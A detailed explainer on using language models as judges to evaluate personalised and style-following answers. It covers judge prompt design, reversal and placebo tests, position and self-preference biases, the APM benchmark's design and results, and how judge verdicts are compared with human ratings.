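> A user asked the question below and wants a verbose answer, meaning one with more explanation, examples and relevant detail than usual. Two answers follow. First check whether each answer addresses the question and is finished. If only one passes, choose it. Otherwise, choose the answer that better suits the user's request. Repetition and long words do not count as detail. Ignore formatting, general polish and factual errors. A separate check covers accuracy. Explain your reasons in two or three sentences, then write "first", "second" or "tie". Choose "tie" if the answers suit the request about equally well.

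Each change addresses a specific problem:

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Defines "verbose" | The judge might otherwise reward elaborate vocabulary |
| Replaces "as much as possible" with "than usual" | Few users want the longest answer possible |
| Penalises repetition, not unnecessary detail | Padding still counts against an answer, but useful detail doesn't |
| Refers to "this user", not most people | The test is about one person's request |
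| Checks first that the answer is finished | Token limits cut many answers short |
| Excludes polish and formatting | Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose |
| Leaves accuracy to a separate check | A single verdict would hide whether an answer lost on style or on truth |
| Requests reasons before the verdict | The judge has to compare the answers before it commits to one |

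In Soumik's study, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%, but the other four judges gained 2 percentage points or less.

To judge conciseness, the evaluator would define the trait as "no longer than a clear, sufficient answer needs to be" and replace the sentence about repetition. A judge told to ignore polish may not do so, so the evaluator can use the reversal test for length bias to check whether the judge follows the new wording.

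### Testing a judge with opposites

Spohn and colleagues found that existing tests of judges focus on general helpfulness and safety, so they designed a test for style that needs no human ratings. Each candidate judge reads the same set of ordinary responses and gives each response two scores from 1 to 10 for every trait. $s^+$ measures how well the response follows the trait, and $s^-$ measures how well it avoids the trait.

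A consistent judge that gives 10 for being elaborate should give 1 for avoiding it, and a 7 should go with a 4. The two scores should therefore add up to about 11. Spohn and colleagues measure balance as the average of

$$|s^+ + s^- - 11|,$$

where lower is better. They also calculate the correlation between $s^+$ and $s^-$ across responses, which should be close to -1.

Suppose three judges score five answers about the seasons, first for being elaborate and then for avoiding it:

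| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 words | 2 and 9 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 |
| 50 words | 4 and 7 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 5 |
| 100 words | 6 and 4 | 7 and 6 | 6 and 5 |
| 200 words | 8 and 3 | 8 and 8 | 6 and 6 |
| 300 words | 9 and 2 | 9 and 8 | 5 and 6 |
| Average distance from 11 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Correlation | -0.99 | +0.93 | -0.17 |

Judge A passes on both measures. Judge B fails on both because it gives the longest answers high marks for being elaborate and also for avoiding elaboration. Perhaps it is scoring their general quality instead. Judge C does well on balance only because it scores everything near the middle of the scale, as its weak correlation shows. The balance measure is also needed, because a judge that added 2 points to every score could still have a perfect correlation of -1, but the two scores for each answer would add up to 15 on average instead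 of 11.

Spohn and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Only two other candidates, both Qwen models, did similarly well, and they were much slower.

It is safer for the second question to ask whether the text avoids enthusiasm than whether it is gloomy. A neutral text can be neither enthusiastic nor gloomy, so a judge could reasonably give it low scores for both, but it clearly avoids enthusiasm.

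Passing shows that a judge scores consistently, but not that it scores the right trait. For example, a judge that rated responses as "elaborate" for using many rare words could pass perfectly. An evaluator can catch some of these errors by including a few responses whose correct scores are obvious, such as a long answer in very plain words.

### Both orders, and what to do with ties

The usual precaution against order effects in a pairwise test is to show the judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Soumik kept a verdict if both runs agreed and otherwise recorded a tie, then measured how often the judges matched the correct verdict on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and LLMBar. In LLMBar, one answer is clearly better, but the other looks appealing on the surface.

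| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Soumik advises against swapping the answer order on tests like LLMBar, but the losses probably come from how the study scores ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in both orders on 70% of pairs, the worse answer in both on 10%, and a different answer in each order on the other 20%. With only one order, it gets about half of that 20% right, for a total of about 80%. Scoring that 20% as ties lowers the total to 70%, although the judge is no worse.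 Counting each tie as half right brings the total back to 80%.

When comparing systems, an evaluator can likewise give each system half a win if the two orders disagree. The evaluator can also usefully report how often the verdict changes between orders. Soumik's judges had almost no overall preference for the first or second position on pairs of identical answers, but a judge's verdicts can still change often if it favours the first answer about as often as the second. With both orders, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs. This fell to 12.5% when Soumik also asked for criteria scores and step-by-step reasoning, so better instructions probably made its verdicts less dependent on order.

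How ties are counted can change a headline result. In its weakest setting on the Personal questions (concise answers by Llama-2-7B), Amulet won 47% of comparisons and tied 21%, so it lost the other 32%. Its win rate is 47% if ties count as losses, 57.5% if they count as half-wins and 59.5% if the evaluator excludes them. Zhang and colleagues report wins and ties separately, so readers can calculate all three.

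### Repeats, model families and versions

Running the judge several times reduces random variation. If a judge picks the right answer in a particular pair 70% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time. If it gets the pair wrong every time because it is biased toward bullet points, more runs won't help.

Fu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable word at each step. That makes results easier to reproduce but hides how close a decision was. A judge that gives the first answer a 51% probability and one that gives it 99% would both pick it. Repeating the judgement a few times at a higher temperature on a sample of pairs would show the difference.

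The judge should come from a different model family than the systems it compares, in case it favours text like its own. The evidence for this bias is mixed. When Soumik's judges compared answers by Gemini and Claude, they did not consistently prefer those from their own family. Using a separate judge also reduces the risk of shared blind spots. In PREF, one model writes the general criteria, adapts them to the user and scores the answer, so if it misinterprets "creative", the error could affect all three steps. A second judge is a useful check even when the first seems reliable, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated plain prompting very differently in *T-POP*.

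The extra judge needn't be expensive. In Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement with people on MT-Bench, 71.0%, when it used criteria, reasoning and both orders of the answers. It cost about 0.1 cents per comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost 1.5 cents and reached 69.5% with the same instructions. Comparing all five systems in the earlier example would cost about $5 with Flash and $75 with Claude. However, the study tested judgments of general quality, so the cheaper judge might not do as well on a user's taste.

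The evaluator should record the exact version of the judge, because a provider can change the model behind a general name. Fu and colleagues give a dated version for Claude 3 Haiku but only the general name for GPT-4.1 mini. Providers eventually withdraw dated versions, but anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight judge such as gpt-oss-120b. If the judge has to change during a project, the evaluator can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred saved pairs before comparing results across the change.

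## When judges reward good writing instead of the requested style

Spohn and colleagues ran a placebo experiment to find out what a judge responds to when it scores personalisation. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 ordinary prompts under three conditions: with no special instruction, with an instruction to be warm, and with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. The last condition is the placebo because the model received no information about any user. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a far smaller model, also answered the prompts with no special instruction.

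The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated every answer from 1 to 10 for overall quality. It also rated how well personalised the answer was, once with no information about the user, once with a random list of style attributes, and once with a fictional persona:

| Answers | Quality | Personalisation, no profile | Personalisation, style attributes | Personalisation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
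| Larger model, placebo | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Larger model, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Smaller model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

When the judge had no profile, the placebo raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89. This is the largest effect but also the easiest to excuse, since the judge could only rate how personal the answers sounded. The persona column is more worrying. There the judge could have noticed that the answers had nothing to do with the user, yet the placebo still more than doubled the score. (Both scores are very low, and 0.81 is below the bottom of the stated scale, so some ratings must have fallen outside it.)

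The table shows two separate errors. The larger model outscored the smaller one in every personalisation column although neither knew anything about the user, so the judge seems to have given credit for general quality. Quality can't explain the placebo effect, because the quality score fell from 8.06 to 6.46 while the personalisation scores rose. The judge probably responded to the familiar tone. Correcting the personalisation scores for quality alone would make the placebo look even better.

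Some of the increases in the style-attributes column may be deserved. For example, one of the benchmark's attributes is "anxious", and a warm answer could well suit an anxious user.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a similar error with answers that did use information about the user. Every judge rated these answers higher than people did, and open-source judges rated them even higher when they explicitly mentioned one of the user's attributes. People and GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to such mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred answers that used the attributes without naming them.

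Hiding the profile from the judge can cause the opposite error. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator preferred the non-personalised response in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the user's profile. This fell to 54.8% for the same responses when it could. The five evaluators in *PersEvalBench* (2026) were unreliable even with the user's whole history. When a response made too little use of that history, they often noticed a problem but thought the response had used it too much.

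One remedy is to split the judge's task into two steps. The judge in *SaliMory* (2026) first decides whether a response uses anything from the user's stored history, and only then rates how well it does so. The placebo answers should fail the first step, but so could a good response to a style preference, because nothing in a short answer shows that the model shortened it based on the user's history.

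### How APM makes the errors cancel

Spohn and colleagues designed APM so that a judge can have these biases without rewarding a generic system on average. The benchmark works as follows:

1. The judge scores each response on ten narrow traits, such as how elaborate it is. Neither end of a trait is better than the other.
2. Each simulated user has an attribute that shows in their writing, such as being enthusiastic or the opposite. A model rewrites ordinary prompts in that style to create the user's history.
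3. A random mapping links each attribute to a preferred trait. In one run, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers, and in another they might want answers that are anything but elaborate. The systems under test never see the mapping.
4. A response earns the judge's score for a trait if the user wants that trait, and minus the score if the user wants the opposite. Both signs are equally likely.

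In symbols, the list $a_u$ describes user $u$, with +1 for an attribute the user shows, -1 for its opposite and 0 for everything else. The mapping is a table of numbers $C$, and the reward for a response $y$ is

$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y), \qquad p_u = C a_u,$$

where $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for trait $j$ and $p_{u,j}$ is how much the user wants that trait.

The central theorem concerns a system that ignores the user's history and writes a response $y_0$. Suppose that every entry of $C$ averages zero over the random draws, and that the draw doesn't depend on the users, prompts or responses. Then the system's expected reward is exactly zero, whatever the judge. The proof takes one line:

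$$E[r] = \sum_{j,i} E[C_{ji}]\; E[a_{u,i}\, J_j(y_0)] = 0.$$

The mapping is independent of everything else, so each expected value is the product of two factors. The first factor is zero and the second contains all of the judge's biases, so each expected value is zero however large the biases are.

Suppose a judge scores a generic answer 8 for "elaborate". One user wants elaborate answers and another wants the opposite, so the rewards are +8 and -8, which average 0. If a more lenient judge scored the same answer 10, the average would still be 0. A system that adapts to each user might write an answer that scores 8 for the first user and a plainer one that scores 3 for the second. Its rewards would be +8 and -3, which average +2.5.

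The random mapping is needed even when users with opposite wishes are paired. The prompts are in the user's own style, and a generic model may well answer an enthusiastic prompt more persuasively than a dry one. If enthusiastic users always wanted persuasive answers, that model would earn a positive reward without learning anything about them. With a random mapping, enthusiastic users want the opposite just as often.

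A second theorem covers comparisons between two systems that both ignore the user's history. If each preference is as likely as its opposite, each system wins exactly half the time, counting ties as half-wins.

Spohn and colleagues also rescored the placebo answers in this way. For each trait they flipped the judge's score at random, so that an 8 became a 3, and averaged the results. All four sets of answers scored between 5.40 and 5.52, where 5.5 is neutral, so the placebo no longer had any advantage. However, a judge that picked its scores at random would also average 5.5, so this check shows only that generic answers get no undeserved credit, not that the judge would notice real personalisation.

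### APM's results and what they leave open

In the main experiment, systems trained on scores from 4,000 simulated users and then answered 1,000 new ones, with two earlier prompts from each. Spohn and colleagues repeated this with ten random mappings. These are the average numbers of wins per loss against the non-personalised baseline, without ties:

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
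| No personalisation | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Examples of what similar users liked | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Summaries of what similar users liked | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| Learned prompt based on the user's history | n/a | 1.00 |
| Predict the main preference, then state it | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| State the true main preference | 2.88 | 1.64 |

A ratio of 1.79 means the best method won 64% of decided comparisons. The ratio rose to 2.21 with four earlier prompts instead of two, so a large part of the difficulty is working out what the user wants.

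Even with the true preference, the model lost about a quarter of decided comparisons with Qwen and more than a third with Llama. The paper points out that short factual questions leave little room for style and that a generic answer sometimes suits the user by luck. Judge errors could also contribute.

The win-loss ratio doesn't account for lost accuracy. Qwen with the best method scored 10.5 points below the baseline's 81% on TruthfulQA. That is about 55% more wrong answers, though Spohn and colleagues describe the side effects as generally small.

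The theorem also doesn't establish whether the judge understands the traits. A judge that mistakes rare words for elaboration would reward a system for adding them for one user and removing them for the other. Because the systems learn from the same judge's scores, they could pick up its misunderstandings, much as T-POP could pick up GPT-4o's. The design protects against false credit, but it can miss real success if the judge hardly distinguishes the two styles. If such a judge gave the adapted answers 6 and 5 instead of 8 and 3, the average reward would shrink from +2.5 to +0.5.

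Arbitrary preferences may not resemble real ones. If people who write tersely do tend to want terse answers, a system that guesses this will help many of its users, but APM gives no credit for the guess. The benchmark also assumes that thousands of users share one mapping from writing style to preferences, which a system can learn from their scores. Real people with the same writing style may want different things. APM is best understood as a test of whether a system can learn preferences from evidence, and a company would still have to check whether its own users' writing contains such evidence.

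### When style outweighs substance

Spohn and colleagues worried about judges that reward quality when they should reward style. Judges and reward models also make the reverse mistake. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example in which a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat:

| Explanation | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short, says the cat illustrates superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
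| Short, says it illustrates entanglement | No | 4.47 |
| Same error, plus a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

Getting the physics right was worth 0.01 and the extra clause 0.19.

RM-Bench tests this. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer, so that the reward model couldn't pick the correct one by recognising a stronger model's style. The exceptions are harmful requests, where another model wrote the dangerous answer. Each answer has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the same style in three, and the plainer style in three.

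Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models of the time, averaged about 70% over all nine but only 46.6% on the three in which the incorrect answer looked better, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The result is two years old, but researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tests a way of removing such biases.

RM-Bench treats detail as a distraction, but in a test of preference following, the user may have asked for detail. An evaluator could reuse the nine comparisons by asking the judge separately which answer is correct and which better suits a user who wants detail. When the incorrect answer is the more detailed one, the two verdicts should differ, and a judge that picks the same answer both times is confusing correctness with style.

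Soumik found that formatting alone can also sway a judge. The preference for markdown (text with headings and bullet points) over plain prose, measured in the same way as the length bias, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. If the requested trait doesn't involve layout, the evaluator can strip the formatting from both answers before judging.

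### When the judge comes from the same family

A judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may simply be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily a study can confuse the two. Four families of open models judged one another's answers, and no model judged its own. These are the results for two families, where support is the average share of a comparison that a judge awarded to the family's answers:

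| | Qwen 2.5 | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average support from the other judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Average support that its own family's judge gave the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Naive bias (first row minus third) | +0.160 | -0.004 |
| Corrected bias (first row minus second) | +0.076 | +0.076 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased under the corrected measure, which compares different judges on the same answers. Across the four model families, the corrected bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The naive measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral, but it mostly measures answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest.

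Familiarity may explain much of the effect. The judges assigned roughly twice the probability to each token when the text came from their own model family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Removing the rubric made little difference, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. These are the results for three of the judges:

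| Judge | Places gained by its own answers | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |

A judge's bias toward its own answers is measured more fairly by how many places higher it ranks them than the other judges do than by its win rate. By win rate, Opus looks extremely biased and Qwen only slightly, but the other judges also ranked Opus's answers near the top, at about 2.0 on average. Opus ranked them about one place higher, which was the most it could do. Because of this limit, the difference in places isn't comparable between models whose answers differ so much in quality.

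Doctors haven't yet reviewed the answers, so the other judges' rankings could be wrong. A model that favors one treatment will probably recommend it and later rate that recommendation highly. This makes it a poor independent judge, even if it has no bias toward its own text.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another innocent explanation for self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose almost at random between answers to it, and so sometimes pick its own wrong answer. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how far the judge's support fell. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers 39.1% support on average, and this fell by only 6.8 points after the swap. For Gemma-2-9B, support started at 43.5% and fell by 22.9 points. About half of the earlier findings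 they re-examined were no longer statistically significant, but some self-preference remained.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) turned programming tests into yes/no criteria for judges. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass it if GPT-5 had written the code than if an unrelated model had. The same explanation may apply here, since if GPT-5 misunderstood a problem when writing the code, it could easily misunderstand it again when judging. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 favored its own code even though the criteria were objective. Majority votes by judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

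None of these studies asked for a particular style. In most tests of preference following, both answers come from the same base model, so a judge from that family may favour both about equally. If judges favour predictable text, however, they could score the non-personalised baseline higher, because a model's default answer is probably its most predictable one. This would make personalisation look less successful than it is.

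### Reversing the criterion

A more direct check on any judge is to reverse the user's preference and see whether the verdict changes, as in the test for length bias. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a large dataset for this purpose. Each prompt has two answers and two criteria, and each criterion favours a different answer. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion calls for nutritional and historical facts, and the other for the effect on the food industry.

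Sometimes the judge sees only a situation that implies the criterion, such as a pupil who needs the essay for a nutrition class. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Judge | No criterion | Stated criterion | Situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same reward model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
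| People (100 examples) | n/a | 97% | 95% |

As in APM, a judge that ignores the user can't do better than chance, but many tests lack this property. On Preference Bench, which also comes with written criteria, GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.0% with the criterion and 85.4% without it, so a high score there is almost no evidence that a judge uses the criterion.

Pitis and colleagues also told judges to give poor responses higher ratings. A judge that followed this instruction would almost always pick the answer that people normally consider worse. On Preference Bench, GPT-4 Turbo still picked the better answer 31% of the time, and Llama 3 8B Instruct did so 87% of the time. These models are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new judge.

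Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much worse results with yes/no criteria for medical answers. When they reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer that met it with one that violated it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of cases.

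The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is small, so stronger judges would probably do better. Some of the verdicts that stayed the same when the criterion was reversed may also be correct. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the right dose" and the reverse, "gives a wrong dose". Comparing two answers avoids this problem if each criterion clearly favours one of them.

The numbers on a rating scale can affect a judge's ratings. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered rating scales while keeping the description of each level, so that a judge might have to give the most concise answers a 1 instead of a 5. After the ratings were converted back, the renumbering had affected every judge to some degree. An evaluator who scores traits from 1 to 10 can run part of the test with the scale reversed and check whether the ranking of the systems stays the same.

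Reward models need a similar check if they take the user's preference as input, as ArmoRM apparently did in the *Amulet* test. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduced RABench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can apply a principle written in ordinary language.

An evaluator could write pairs of answers in which the more creative one is less well written. For example, one answer about the seasons might be polished but plain, and the other inventive but slightly clumsy. A judge that picks the polished answer both for a user who wants creativity and for one who wants plain prose is probably scoring quality. The clumsiness has to be mild, because a user who likes creative answers could still reasonably reject a badly written one.

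## Checking the judge against people

Reversing a criterion shows whether a judge uses it, but only people can decide whether a 90-word answer was short enough. To measure how often the judge is right, an evaluator collects human verdicts on some of the responses it judged and compares them with the judge's verdicts. Agreement in published comparisons ranges from near-perfect to very low, and much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparisons.

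### Whose verdict counts

A human judgment can come from the user who asked, a third party who knows something about that user, or a panel whose ratings the evaluator averages. The user's own judgment is the best standard, but users are hard to recruit, and a benchmark with simulated users has no real users to ask, so most studies rely on third parties.

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how well third parties can guess a person's answers. It used 300 cases from OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with each participant's answers and demographic details. Three crowd workers read a description of the participant and guessed which of two answers that person had given. The majority guess was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An evaluator who checked the judge against the crowd's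 guesses would be using reference answers that were wrong more than a third of the time.

Third parties should be much better at judging responses when the user has stated a preference. Anyone can see that 300 words on the seasons won't suit somebody who asked for one sentence. In close cases, though, only the user knows whether 90 words are too many. A panel of third parties is enough to check the judge when the users are simulated and have no preferences beyond the stated ones.

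### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Here are invented verdicts on whether 100 responses follow a preference:

| | Person: follows | Person: doesn't follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: follows | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Judge: doesn't follow | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree on 90 responses, or 90%. That sounds good, but a judge that passed every response would agree with the person 80% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

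$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. In the table, $p_e$ is 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20, or 0.692, so kappa is 0.208/0.308, or 0.68. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on the share of responses that follow the preference. The judge in the table correctly labels 95% of the responses that follow it (76 of 80) and 70% of those that don't (14 of 20). If 95 of the 100 responses followed the preference and these two rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to 94% and kappa would fall to 0.50. Both rates are therefore worth reporting as well.

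For ratings on a scale, evaluators often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

### Responses that differ by design

Ma and colleagues report some of the highest agreement. Their judge, Qwen2.5-32B, scored both answers to each of 2,830 questions against the user's rubric. It favoured the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5% of pairs, or 99.7% if ties are left out. It contradicted the annotators in nine pairs and gave a tie in 61 others where they saw a difference.

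The paper doesn't report a kappa for this comparison, but its counts give two very different values, depending on how the verdicts are labeled. With the labels "the answer written to fit the user is better", "the other answer is better" and "tie", people gave the first verdict in all but three pairs, chance agreement is 97.4%, and kappa is only 0.03. With the labels "the left answer", "the right answer" and "tie", and the answers in random positions, chance agreement is about 49% and kappa is 0.95. The second kappa is fairer to this judge because it doesn't count recognizing the answer that fits the user as chance agreement. A very low kappa next to high raw agreement can mean that nearly all the verdicts fall into one category.

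The answer pairs are a bigger limitation. In each pair, one answer was meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to avoid it, and the judge had that same rubric. When annotators criticised an answer, the researchers had it rewritten, so few doubtful pairs remained. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 0.97 and 0.12. The judge gave them 0.86 and 0.39, so it scored the answers that avoided the rubric much higher than people did.

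Ma and colleagues then used this judge on a harder problem, scoring the choices of six reward models that each picked the best of 16 answers by a small language model. The reward models' average scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.23. High agreement on answers that people score 0.85 apart is weak evidence that the judge can rank systems whose scores differ by 0.05 or less.

Feng and colleagues obtained their weighted kappa of 0.87 by having GPT-4.1 and two human annotators rate the severity of five kinds of error from 0 to 5, using the same guidelines. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 applied the guidelines as a person would, but it doesn't show that users would find the same errors equally annoying. If the overall figure pools all five kinds of error, it may also be high partly because some kinds are common and others rare, which raters can agree about while disagreeing over individual answers.

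### Personas that reveal little

Dong and colleagues tested judges against the choices of the people described, which is a stricter standard. The judge read a persona, meaning a description of a real person, and picked the response that this person would prefer or had given. Their paper dates from 2024, so its models are old, but the effect of the persona is still instructive. These are GPT-4's results, including its results on the cases where it rated its own certainty at 80 or more out of 100:

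| Dataset | Agreement, all cases | Cases with high certainty | Agreement on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 95% | 46% | 94% |
| PRISM (preferences between chatbot responses) | 73% | 12% | 90% |
| OpinionQA (survey answers) | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| Empathetic Conversation (reactions to news) | 59% | 1% | 4 of 4 |

The task is easiest with Personal Reddit because one of the two responses openly reflects something in the persona. Dong and colleagues compare this to matching "I enjoy outdoor activities" with "I love hiking", and doubt that it tests personalisation at all. In Empathetic Conversation, the articles are so grim that all kinds of people react similarly, so the persona hardly helps.

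The underlying problem, called persona sparsity, is that the description of a user lacks the facts that would predict the user's choice. It would affect tests of style too. For example, knowing that a user is a 45-year-old nurse barely helps a judge predict whether she wants 16 words about the seasons or 300.

To check this explanation, the researchers removed most of the persona. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 was highly certain in 480 cases when given the full persona but in only 10 when given just the person's religion. On PRISM, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right in 88% of those 92 cases. The researchers attribute this to one of the two PRISM responses often being plainly better, whoever was asking. High certainty on PRISM partly reflects this difference in general quality, which an evaluation of personalisation is not meant to measure.

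Dong and colleagues recommend prioritizing the cases where the judge is highly certain when no first-person verdicts are available. Keeping only those cases makes the verdicts more accurate, but on PRISM and OpinionQA it discards about five-sixths or more of the test, including most of the cases where knowing the user would matter. The gain in accuracy also depends on the judge, and GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when it was certain than when it wasn't.

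The paper also reports that GPT-4 beat the crowd workers on high-certainty cases, by 79.2% to 71.4%. But GPT-4 had 48 such cases and the workers had 42, so chance could easily explain the difference. It is safer to conclude that neither could infer much from a persona with few details.

### When people see no improvement

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* covers three stages of personalisation, with human judgments at each. The first stage is inferring facts about a user from past conversations. Llama 3.3 70B did this for 47 real users of a public chatbot and 30 synthetic users from existing benchmarks, and three annotators checked the results. The share of facts they doubted or rejected was about 22 percentage points higher for real users than for synthetic ones. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that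 somebody is learning French.

The next stage is to decide which facts matter for a new question. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five models marked 40 to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about music theory. After training on the human labels, it no longer did, and its precision (the share of its selected facts that people also considered relevant) rose from 27% to 61%.

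In the third stage, five models wrote personalised answers, and the same three annotators compared each one with a generic answer. They did this separately for each relevant fact, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one). They rated the personalised answers no better than the generic ones in 54.6% of cases. Mistakes in the earlier stages can't explain this result, because the models used only the facts that a majority of the annotators had marked as relevant.

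"No better" includes ratings of exactly 3, which mean no preference, so the result doesn't show that most personalised answers were worse. People's average rating was slightly positive, at 3.18. The result also comes from only 80 pairs of answers, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The 1,101 ratings are far from independent, because three people rated several facts for each pair. Comparisons between the five writers are even less reliable, with about 16 pairs each if the researchers divided them evenly.

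These are the averages for people and the five judges:

| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | n/a |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

A judge that rates too generously doesn't necessarily rank answers poorly. Llama inflated its ratings most and still had the highest correlation with people. The paper's text says that open-weight judges had very low correlations, which is true of Gemma and Qwen but not of Llama. An evaluator who only wants to rank answers could accept uniformly high ratings, but one who reports that users will prefer the personalised answers could not.

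The low correlations partly reflect disagreement among the three annotators, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with one another. If a fourth annotator agreed with them equally well, that person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the three. Llama's 0.38 is not far below this, but Gemma's 0.11 is much lower. The researchers also trained small reward models on the human ratings, but these models reached only about 0.3. Because the annotators agree so little, more data of the same kind may not help much.

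None of the annotators was the user the answers were meant for. A real user might have liked an answer that the three annotators found no better, or found it more intrusive than they did. The paper concludes that users should ideally judge the answers themselves.

The choice of judge may also favour some systems. Models that mentioned facts about the user more often in their own answers tended to reward such mentions more as judges. The rank correlation was 0.90, but this is only suggestive because it comes from just five models.

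### Judging one response at a time

*PersEvalBench* tests whether judges can recognise a specific mistake. It contains 403 conversation histories in which earlier information either still matters for a new request or no longer does. In one, a user insists on online-only courses, then gets a more regular work schedule and says that hybrid courses are fine. A good response recommends hybrid courses, while the faulty one still filters for online-only courses.

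The judge reads the history and one response, then decides whether the response uses the history properly, too little or too much. Two graduate students did the same task for 100 of the histories. The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that they and the judges recognised, along with the percentage of good responses that they wrongly flagged:

| | Too little use (36 cases) | Too much use (40) | Wrong fact or weight (24) | Good responses flagged (100) |
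|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 94.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
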